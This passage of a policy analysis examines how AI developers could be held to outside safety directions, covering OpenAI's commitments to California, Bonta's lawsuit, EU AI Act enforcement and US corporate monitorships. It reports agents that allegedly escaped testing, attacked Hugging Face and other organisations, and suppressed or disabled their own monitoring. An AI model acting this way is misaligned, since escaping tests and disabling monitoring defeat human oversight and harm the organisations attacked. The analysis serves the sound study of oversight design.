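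Even so, California's right to sue could protect the committee. If the nonprofit's board abolished it to avoid an unwelcome order, Bonta could go to court, because OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" its authority. Anthropic's scaling policy gives no outsider a comparable right. A smaller change would be harder to challenge, since the memorandum provides for some changes to the committee's authority and requires only notice of them. If the committee kept all its powers and never used them, OpenAI would probably not have broken any terms.

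The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach. The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before the restructuring, when OpenAI still needed them not to object. California did condition its agreement on OpenAI having provided accurate and complete information, and it reserved its other legal rights. These terms gave OpenAI a reason not to mislead the state in 2025, but they give it much less reason to comply with a burdensome order from the committee years later.

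### The board after one year

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not to the company's. He became the nonprofit's second separate director, after Kolter, about seven weeks before the deadline. The memorandum refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could exclude Christiano because he was not on the board in October 2025. Delaware requires only two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board, and his appointment clearly meets that condition.

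Campaigners who want stronger oversight of OpenAI published an *OpenAI Report Card* for the agreement's first anniversary. They accept that appointing Christiano met the requirement but call the appointment the bare minimum. By their count, nine of the nonprofit's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. These include the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026.

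This overlap matters most if the company defies the committee. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not outvote them. A Safety and Security Committee with more than two members would also have to include some of the company's directors. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar criticism in 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

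A director who serves on both boards and halts a release as a member of the committee may have to answer for the lost revenue at the company's next board meeting. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot change that. The case for some overlap is that shared directors know more about the business and must put the mission first on safety questions whichever board they are acting for.

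The campaigners also question the directors' financial independence. Citing documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, they claim that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, which received a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they have no interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

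The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to properly staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee, although the campaigners write in their criticism that the nonprofit must do so. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree. The board could use this right to get engineers to work for the committee, but it does not have to, so a committee of a few part-time directors would not in itself breach the memorandum.

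The public also has little evidence about whether the committee has used its powers, partly because the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions. The committee might have demanded OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither event shows that it did, and OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card directly. When Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in October, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the organisations affected by its agents and published its findings, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His statement addressed the criticism of OpenAI's safety work but not of its boards.

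### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The lawsuit was the first by a US state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without adequate oversight, tested models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security was too weak.

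The state says that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this figure is not a count of cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

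The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reported that OpenAI says it was open with Bonta's office and responded to its requests. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Pusateri told the Associated Press the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

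The lawsuit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither claim requires the state to prove a breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum. The state could still use it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. Both sides kept their rights in any other litigation, so signing the memorandum did not protect OpenAI from other claims.

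Bonta had good reasons not to rely mainly on the memorandum. The memorandum's clearest safety power covers model releases, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. To prove a breach, he would have to show that OpenAI had weakened the committee or withheld promised information. Under the unfair competition law, he can instead argue that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, and seek penalties that the memorandum does not provide.

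Bonta said at a press conference, according to Reuters, that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its development and testing safe. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. The accounts by Reuters, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK mention no request for a monitor to check OpenAI's conduct for the court. But if the court ordered safe testing, somebody would have to judge whether OpenAI was complying.

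The penalties might be small. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. In the earlier model, the 60-day stop costs $600 million, so the state would have to prove 240,000 violations for the penalties to match it. A court could reach a large number of violations by counting every customer OpenAI had misled, but OpenAI cannot know in advance whether it would. The order to change its testing and the loss of profits are probably greater threats than the penalties.

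One of the alleged problems closely resembles the fault in the 60-day example. Bonta said OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast. The memorandum would not have let Bonta order OpenAI to stop its largest training run until it fixed such a fault. The Safety and Security Committee might have had that power, depending on the unpublished contract.

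A court can order a company to stop, but it usually needs more time. California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, almost twice as long as the 60-day stop, and a trial would take much longer. The state could get a temporary order sooner if it persuaded a judge that the danger was urgent, but OpenAI could argue that its engineers needed only a week, and appeal if the judge disagreed.

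## Directions backed by law: the EU AI Act and new US state laws

California had to sue OpenAI to seek changes in how the company tests its models, because their agreement didn't give the state the power to order those changes. A legislature can create that power without the developer's consent. The law then provides a penalty for disobeying and someone to settle disputes, both of which voluntary promises have lacked, and it can do so without specifying in advance what later directions will require.

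The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind many other products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must address dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act uses the term "provider" for a company that puts a model on the EU market.

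### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's online text of the Act sets out four powers, in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What the provider must do or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To assess whether the provider complies with the Act | Answer by the deadline |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Give access, including to source code |
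| Request measures (Article 93) | For measures that reduce a systemic risk, when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Carry out the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to comply with a request | Up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but these requests are in effect directions because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. The Act doesn't list the possible risk-reducing measures, so officials can choose one for a fault nobody foresaw when the law passed. They can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

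The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it decides for itself what the provider must do about the results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The experts' access may extend to model weights and everything the provider's own employees can see, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the experts looked at. METR had to negotiate for its access at Anthropic, whereas an expert appointed by the Commission would have access by law. The developer could object to the expert's independence but could not choose the expert.

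When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but an organisation that has worked inside OpenAI or Anthropic, and so knows best where to look, may have to explain why it is still independent.

In the earlier model, a developer in a close race would obey the 60-day stop only if refusing carried a penalty of at least $450 million. A company with annual sales of $15 billion would face a fine that large only if the Commission imposed the maximum. A company with sales of $20 billion that saw an even chance of the maximum fine or none would face an expected fine of $300 million, so it would keep training.

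Fast growth also weakens the penalty, because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover. A company whose sales have since tripled faces a maximum of 1% of its current turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would accumulate until a developer complied, but sets no rate. For a company with many European customers, losing the right to sell a model in the EU might be a greater threat than the fine.

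### Making an offer binding

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law.

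Suppose a developer offers to halt its largest training run whenever the monitoring of its internal agents fails, and to restart only when an outside evaluator has confirmed the repair. If the developer only published this promise, its board could amend it the following month, as Anthropic's board could amend the promise to pause. If the Commission made the promise binding, the developer could no longer change it alone. A competitor's new model would make stopping more expensive, but the developer would still be bound. The offer would be a precommitment, because the developer would have given someone else the power to punish it for changing its mind.

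This promise leaves open only when the run may restart. Nobody has yet tested whether the Commission would accept a promise to follow all of an evaluator's later safety directions. Article 93 refers to commitments "to implement mitigation measures", and obeying unknown orders may not count as a mitigation measure. The Commission would be more likely to accept a clause that named the risk, the kind of order and how long the order could last.

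It is also unclear what penalty a developer would face for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 does not explicitly list broken commitments among the conduct that can lead to a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments. The developer might therefore face only the original case again, with a broken commitment on its record, unless the EU's Court of Justice treated the commitment as a measure "requested under Article 93".

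A developer also cannot bind itself whenever it likes, because the AI Office must first open a dialogue and the Commission must accept the offer. Most offers will probably come from developers that fear a harsher measure, much as OpenAI made its promises to California when it needed the state not to oppose its restructuring. The Commission could presumably agree to release a developer from its commitment later. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, so a developer that regretted its commitment could ask the US government for help.

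### Limits on the Commission's discretion

The Act protects developers from mistaken or arbitrary directions mainly through procedure. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. An evaluation may follow an alert from a panel of independent scientists, which under the panel's rules requires at least a simple majority. The Commission may request a measure only where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 94, which carries over a rule from EU product-safety law, the authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, except in urgent cases.

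Fines come with stronger protections. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a voluntary code of practice.

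The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the possibility of an increase should discourage weak appeals.

These rules make the Commission far more accountable than an evaluator with an unlimited clause would be. But the Commission investigates, gives the direction and sets the fine, and an independent court reviews the case only at the end. The Court would almost certainly rule long after a 60-day stop was over. If the developer won, the Court could cancel a fine for refusing but could not give back 60 days lost by obeying. A developer confident of its case therefore has some reason to refuse and appeal.

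The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence, on a first look, shows a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include keeping a model off the market.

### Could Brussels order the 60-day stop?

An employee could report the broken monitoring to the AI Office, which has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Loss of control is one of the risks the Act covers, so an evaluation might well raise the serious concern that Article 93 requires.

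The Commission's power to then stop the training run is less certain. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) also quotes a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping" before release. The developer would argue that its unfinished model fits this description.

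The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, a duty that KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* describes. If the agents evading the monitoring run on a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could also cite that fact. The second argument may be stronger, but it supports restricting those agents more clearly than stopping work on their successor.

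After AI models escaped from tests in summer 2026, Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the EU AI Act covers such escapes. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that reading prevails, the Act would probably also cover faults in internal monitoring.

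Timing is also a problem, because the AI Office would have to get access, evaluate the model and normally allow ten working days for a response, while the engineers expect to finish the repair in one week. The Commission could more easily delay the finished model's release in Europe than stop the run. A developer that expected a delay might stop the run voluntarily, or finish it and release the model elsewhere first.

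### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began by asking for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Office's first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

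The AI Office also asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about three organisations that its models had hacked during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had already found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. METR could have published the same complaint, but the Commission can fine a company that does not answer.

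KultureGeek reported that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond the first of its four powers with either company. Its enforcement powers had existed for only 124 of those days, but that is still more than twice as long as the 60-day stop.

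Part of the reason may be a lack of staff. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that even fewer outside experts were qualified to evaluate them. He cited the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups the law with the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York. The audit produces a finding, but as Charnock and colleagues describe the audit requirement, it doesn't let the auditor order repairs or halt a training run. A bad report would therefore matter only if someone else acted on it, such as a state official who could show that the developer had broken the law.

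An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given private evaluators more leverage. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifier could have set conditions and withdrawn the certificate if the developer failed to meet them.

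In the 60-day dispute, such a certifier could tell the developer to stop or lose its certificate. The developer would then weigh the $600 million cost of stopping against the value of its legal protection, which depends on how likely it thinks a lawsuit is. But certification was voluntary, so a developer could go without it or look for a more lenient certifier.

The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to register with the state, and would have created a way to report their misconduct. This would have made auditors more accountable but would not have let them require anything of a developer. Neither bill would have given an outside evaluator both the power to direct developers and a duty to answer for mistakes, though combining the two approaches would come closer to doing so.

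### A power to block releases

Amodei proposes that the US government go further than any of these states. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass tests before carrying passengers. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, much like the certifiers in SB 813.

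Such a law would bind every company above the threshold, unlike the voluntary White House Accord that Anthropic signed three months later. It would address Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its own promise to pause, which was that careless rivals would not pause. It would also avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

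However, the proposal concerns the release of models. Two of Amodei's four risks, loss of control and automated research, can arise inside the company while a model is still in training. A government with only the power to block the finished model's release could not order the 60-day stop.

The government may not have the expertise to use such a power well. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs, and he proposes that private testers supply it. But these testers would draw on the same small pool of specialists that Christoph describes, many of whom already work with the companies. They would therefore face the same shortage, at least until higher demand attracts more people to the field.

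Amodei also accepts that legislation is slow and thinks early government action is at least a year behind the technology. A law can partly avoid this delay by creating the power now and leaving the details to testers, as the EU did. Requiring approval before release also shifts the burden of delay to the developer, who has to wait for a decision before selling the model. Under the EU law, a model stays on sale while officials investigate, unless they find grounds for interim measures.

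That could keep useful models from the public for a long time. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants medical regulators to move faster. He defends treating AI differently by arguing that in medicine he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks, while in AI he worries more about the risks. But a company with a harmless model could still face a long delay. A deadline for the tester would help if the law also specified what happens when the tester misses it.

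The most serious danger may be political abuse, because a government that can block a model could punish a developer it dislikes or delay the competitors of one it favours. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and require protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Based on the EU's rules, those protections might include written reasons, a hearing, access to the evidence and an appeal to a court. Even with these protections, a developer delayed for six months before winning in court might already have lost its customers.

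Officials can also show favouritism by not acting. If a test found that a favoured company's model was dangerous, they might decline to block it, and courts are usually more willing to overturn an order than to force a government to issue one. Publishing the tester's conclusion before the government decides would at least let the public see such a choice.

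## Company monitors in US criminal and antitrust cases

Companies accused of crimes in the United States have promised the Department of Justice that they will carry out recommendations that have not yet been written. They usually make this promise in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges, put them on hold for a few years, and drop them if the company meets the agreement's terms. The agreement may require the company to hire a monitor.

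These agreements describe the monitor's proposals as recommendations, but the company cannot freely decline them. The agreements are a closer precedent for an open-ended promise to follow an evaluator's safety directions than anything an AI developer is publicly known to have signed.

### Ericsson's promise

The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson signed such an agreement in 2019. It admitted to a scheme to bribe officials in Djibouti and to accounting violations there and in China, Vietnam, Indonesia and Kuwait. Under the Department of Justice's *United States v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), it paid a criminal penalty of about $521 million and accepted a monitor for three years. Ericsson then broke the agreement, pleaded guilty in 2023 and had to keep the monitor for a fourth year. The terms for that year are in the Department of Justice's *Independent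 Compliance Monitor* (2023).

Ericsson had to adopt every recommendation in the monitor's next report within 90 days. If it considered one unduly burdensome, contrary to law, impractical, excessively expensive "or otherwise inadvisable", it had 20 days to tell the monitor and the Department in writing. It also had to propose an alternative "designed to achieve the same objective or purpose". Ericsson and the monitor then had 30 days to agree. If they failed, Ericsson had to consult the Department, which could consider the recommendation and the company's reasons when judging whether Ericsson had kept its agreement. Ericsson did not have to carry out the disputed recommendation in the meantime.

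The deadlines became shorter as the monitorship went on.

| Step | First report (2019 terms) | Follow-up reports (2019 terms) | Fourth report (2023 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in writing | 60 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Adopt all uncontested recommendations | 180 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| Negotiate after an objection | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Department reaches a view | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |

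The permitted objections are even broader than an exception for harm to a developer's competitive position, because a company can call anything it dislikes inadvisable. Ericsson would have promised almost nothing if it had judged its own objections, but the Department decided whether a refusal broke the agreement. An objection only gave Ericsson more time, and Ericsson had to propose an alternative.

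Ericsson also had to certify at the end that it had implemented all the monitor's recommendations or the agreed alternatives. If it had stalled on a recommendation until time ran out, its managers could not have honestly signed the certificate.

In *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, Grindler (2010) told Department of Justice prosecutors that they should generally address only whether a company had complied with its agreement with the government, and should not imply that they would arbitrate contractual disputes between the company and its monitor. A company that refuses to follow its monitor's recommendation therefore risks being found in breach, without knowing how the Department will view its reasons.

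The monitor could also recommend only changes that improved Ericsson's programme for complying with anti-corruption laws. It could ask for better checks on sales agents, for example, but could not redesign the company's products.

The clause would be too slow to enforce the 60-day stop. A developer that accepted the recommendation would still have 90 days to implement it, by which time the monitoring should be working again. A developer that objected on day 20, and offered to repair the fault in a week without stopping, could keep training through 30 days of negotiation and for as long as the Department then took to reach a view. The evaluator could rightly reply that this alternative would let unwatched agents keep working during the repair, which the stop is partly meant to prevent, but the Department's agreement would come too late to matter.

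Delay does less harm in a dispute about accounting controls than in one about an urgent danger. For urgent dangers, an AI developer's version of the clause would need deadlines measured in days and a duty to stop the disputed activity while the dispute continues.

### What a breach cost

Ericsson had given prosecutors nearly everything they needed to convict it. It had admitted the facts in writing, agreed not to contradict them in public or in court, and agreed to let prosecutors use them at trial. It had also given prosecutors extra time to bring charges. Prosecutors could decide in their "sole discretion" whether Ericsson had broken the agreement, but they had to give it written notice and 30 days to explain itself.

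Courts do little to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement while it is in force. A district judge claimed the power to review and approve the one that the bank HSBC made in 2012. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that judges should not regularly supervise these agreements without good cause, according to JD Supra's *Second Circuit Limits District Courts*. This strengthens the threat of prosecution, but a company whose monitor is mistaken has to rely on prosecutors to notice.

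The 2019 agreement put the range for Ericsson's fine at about $613 million to $1.23 billion. Ericsson had paid $521 million, so a later fine at the top of the range would have cost it about $704 million more. That exceeds the $450 million penalty needed in the earlier model to make a developer in a close race obey the 60-day stop.

Ericsson paid about $207 million for its breach, according to the Department of Justice's *Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson*. It also pleaded guilty, was put on probation until June 2024 and had to keep its monitor for an extra year. The Department found the breach in October 2021 (Willkie 2024), but Ericsson did not plead guilty until 17 months later.

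Ericsson's breach involved failing to disclose information to prosecutors fully and on time, rather than refusing a recommendation. The Department of Justice's *Factual Basis for Breach* (2023) lists evidence that the company handed over late or not at all. In a 2011 email, one executive told another that the agent who had helped win a contract in Djibouti was a foreign official "in person!" Prosecutors received it in May 2021, a month after Ericsson gave it to a foreign authority. Other records were in safes and locked cabinets in the basements of Ericsson's headquarters in Sweden. Ericsson also omitted important details when it told prosecutors about an investigation in Iraq, and corrected this only after journalists asked in 2022.

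The case shows that prosecutors will punish a company for withholding information, which is one way an AI developer could avoid unwelcome directions. It doesn't show what they would do to a company that disclosed everything and then refused an expensive recommendation. Such a refusal would probably be harder to punish, because it is easy to prove that a company hid an email, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a measure is "excessively expensive".

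### Choosing and paying the monitor

The Justice Department had few rules for corporate monitors until criticism of one monitor's fee apparently prompted its first general guidance. Former Attorney General John Ashcroft was to receive between $28 million and $52 million from a company for an 18-month monitorship, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors* (2008).

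Acting Deputy Attorney General Craig Morford issued that guidance, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), which set out nine principles. No US attorney or division head could choose or veto a monitor alone. A committee had to consider the candidates, and the Deputy Attorney General's office had to approve the choice. The company had to promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ended. The monitor's duties were to be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk that the company would repeat its misconduct.

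Morford gave companies more freedom to reject a monitor's recommendations than Ericsson later had. He wrote that a company's officers and directors remained responsible for running it, so they should evaluate whether to adopt the recommendations. If they declined, the company or the monitor should report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government, which could take them into account. This is close to the "follow or explain" form, except that the government receiving the explanation can prosecute the company.

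Two years later, government auditors found that most of the companies they surveyed did not know how the Department could help with complaints about a monitor's work or cost. Grindler, who then held Morford's post, responded by telling prosecutors to explain the Department's role in each agreement. He offered model wording that let a company propose an alternative to a monitor's recommendation if it served the same purpose, and raise the monitorship's scope and cost at a meeting held at least once a year. Ericsson's clause derives from this wording but is stricter, with a stated duty to adopt recommendations and fixed deadlines.

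The usual ban on employing the monitor had grown to two years by Ericsson's 2019 case. Ericsson proposed and ranked three candidates, but the prosecutors chose the monitor. The prosecutors, but not Ericsson, could remove a monitor who did the job badly. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose their own evaluators.

The Justice Department's policy on when to use monitors has changed with its leadership. In March 2023, the Department told prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against monitors and to weigh ten factors, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the head of the Criminal Division, was more sceptical, saying that "the value monitors add is often outweighed by the costs they impose", as quoted in Subject to Inquiry's *DOJ Signals Shift in White Collar Enforcement* (2025).

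*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) kept Morford's principles but added controls on spending. Every agreement with a monitor must cap hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job and an updated estimate before each phase, which cannot start until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against "monitor overreach".

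Before imposing a monitor, prosecutors must consider four things: the risk of further crimes that would significantly affect US interests, oversight by other regulators, the company's compliance programme and culture, and its ability to test its own controls. Oversight by foreign regulators counts, so an AI developer could argue that the EU's AI Office already watches it closely enough, although prosecutors might reply that the office has little experience and few staff.

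The Department also reviewed its existing monitorships, according to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?*. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that it ended some early and kept others. In March 2026, the Department adopted a corporate enforcement policy that applies Department-wide. Companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate will not have to accept a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Antitrust cases are an exception, as DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes. The Antitrust Division has had its own procedure for selecting monitors since January 2025, set out in Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (2025).

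The decline began before the policy changed. The Fraud Section, which handles foreign bribery and other corporate fraud, imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One*. These figures exclude monitorships imposed by other parts of the Department, such as the one TD Bank agreed to when it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

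TD Bank's failure closely resembles the fault in the 60-day example. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank received an outside monitor as part of its punishment, after the gap had lasted more than six years.

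Ericsson could not release itself from its agreement, but the Justice Department could end the monitorship early if it decided that circumstances had changed enough. A developer that made a similar promise to a government would be bound only as long as the government chose to enforce it. This limits how far outsiders could rely on the promise, because a lobbying campaign or an election could loosen it without the developer breaking its terms.

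### Apple and its monitor

Courts can also impose a monitor on a company that has not agreed to one. In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote of the federal district court in Manhattan found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered Apple to accept a monitor for two years and in October appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. He was to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and training, as they stood 90 days after his appointment, were reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations.

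Apple began complaining within weeks. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and his first bill, for two weeks' work, came to about $138,000. He wanted to interview senior executives and board members immediately, though the 90 days had barely begun. Apple argued that he was running an open-ended investigation of its business and had a financial interest in expanding it. Apple also objected when Cote proposed to let Bromwich speak to her without its lawyers present, and she withdrew the proposal.

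In January 2014, Cote refused to suspend the monitorship or remove Bromwich. She held that he had acted within his authority and that Apple had raised many of its objections too late. She also suggested that Apple's reaction confirmed that it needed a monitor.

That last remark raises a concern for anyone designing an appeal against an evaluator. If the arbiter treats a complaint as evidence of a bad attitude, the company has reason to keep quiet even when it is right. Galeotti later warned prosecutors against a similar inference, writing that a company does not necessarily take compliance lightly because it tries to explain why a monitor's proposal is unnecessary. He added that prosecutors should not assume the monitor is intruding, either.

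The Second Circuit let the monitorship continue in February 2014, but only under a narrow reading of Cote's order, which the government had accepted in court. Under that reading, Bromwich could demand documents and interviews only if they were relevant to assessing Apple's compliance programme and training, and he could not investigate whether Apple's executives were obeying the law.

In May 2015 the same court upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich. He had filed a statement supporting the government against Apple, which the court called the opposite of best practice for a court-appointed monitor, but it did not think Cote had abused her discretion by keeping him. The monitorship ended that October, after the Justice Department advised against extending it. The Department said Apple's compliance programme had improved, although Apple had never worked well with the monitor.

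Bromwich's discretion was therefore subject to review. Apple could object in writing, go to the judge and then appeal, and about four months after his appointment the appeals court restricted what he could ask for. It could do so because the order described his task precisely enough for judges to tell what fell outside it. If a contract let an evaluator give "every safety direction" it saw fit, an appeals court would have much less basis for limiting those directions.

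The courts gave Apple less help when its monitor stayed within his task but, in Apple's view, was expensive and aggressive. By the time the Second Circuit ruled on removing him, less than five months of the monitorship remained. The 2025 fee controls address part of this problem in advance. They would also suit an evaluator, since one who charges by the hour earns more from a longer investigation.

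The Apple case is weaker evidence about whether a company will follow a monitor's advice, because the dispute was over the monitor's access and fees. Improving antitrust training would also have cost Apple far less than a 60-day stop would cost an AI developer.

### Whether monitors change conduct

The evidence that monitorships change what companies do is thin. Apple's programme improved, by the Justice Department's own account. In March 2024, three months before Ericsson's monitorship ended, its monitor certified that the company's anti-corruption programme was well designed and working effectively. But the certification did not measure whether employees were paying fewer bribes.

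Ericsson's breach is also weak evidence about how well monitors work. The monitor started work in June 2020, and the company handed over the files from its basements in April 2021. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that the monitor found them. But the monitor's job was to assess current controls, not to investigate old crimes, so this does not show that the monitor failed.

Two obstacles make it hard to measure whether monitors work. First, their reports are normally secret. Ericsson's agreement, for example, kept them confidential because they would contain business secrets and because publication might discourage cooperation or disrupt investigations. Second, prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies with serious misconduct and weak controls. If monitored companies reoffend more often than others, the monitors may have been useless, or the companies may have been worse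 to begin with. Even a lower rate of reoffending might be explained by the fine and the change of management.

Comparing the monitorships that the Department ended early in 2025 with those it kept would not solve this, since the Department presumably ended the ones it thought least necessary. No published study appears to have assigned monitors to companies at random.

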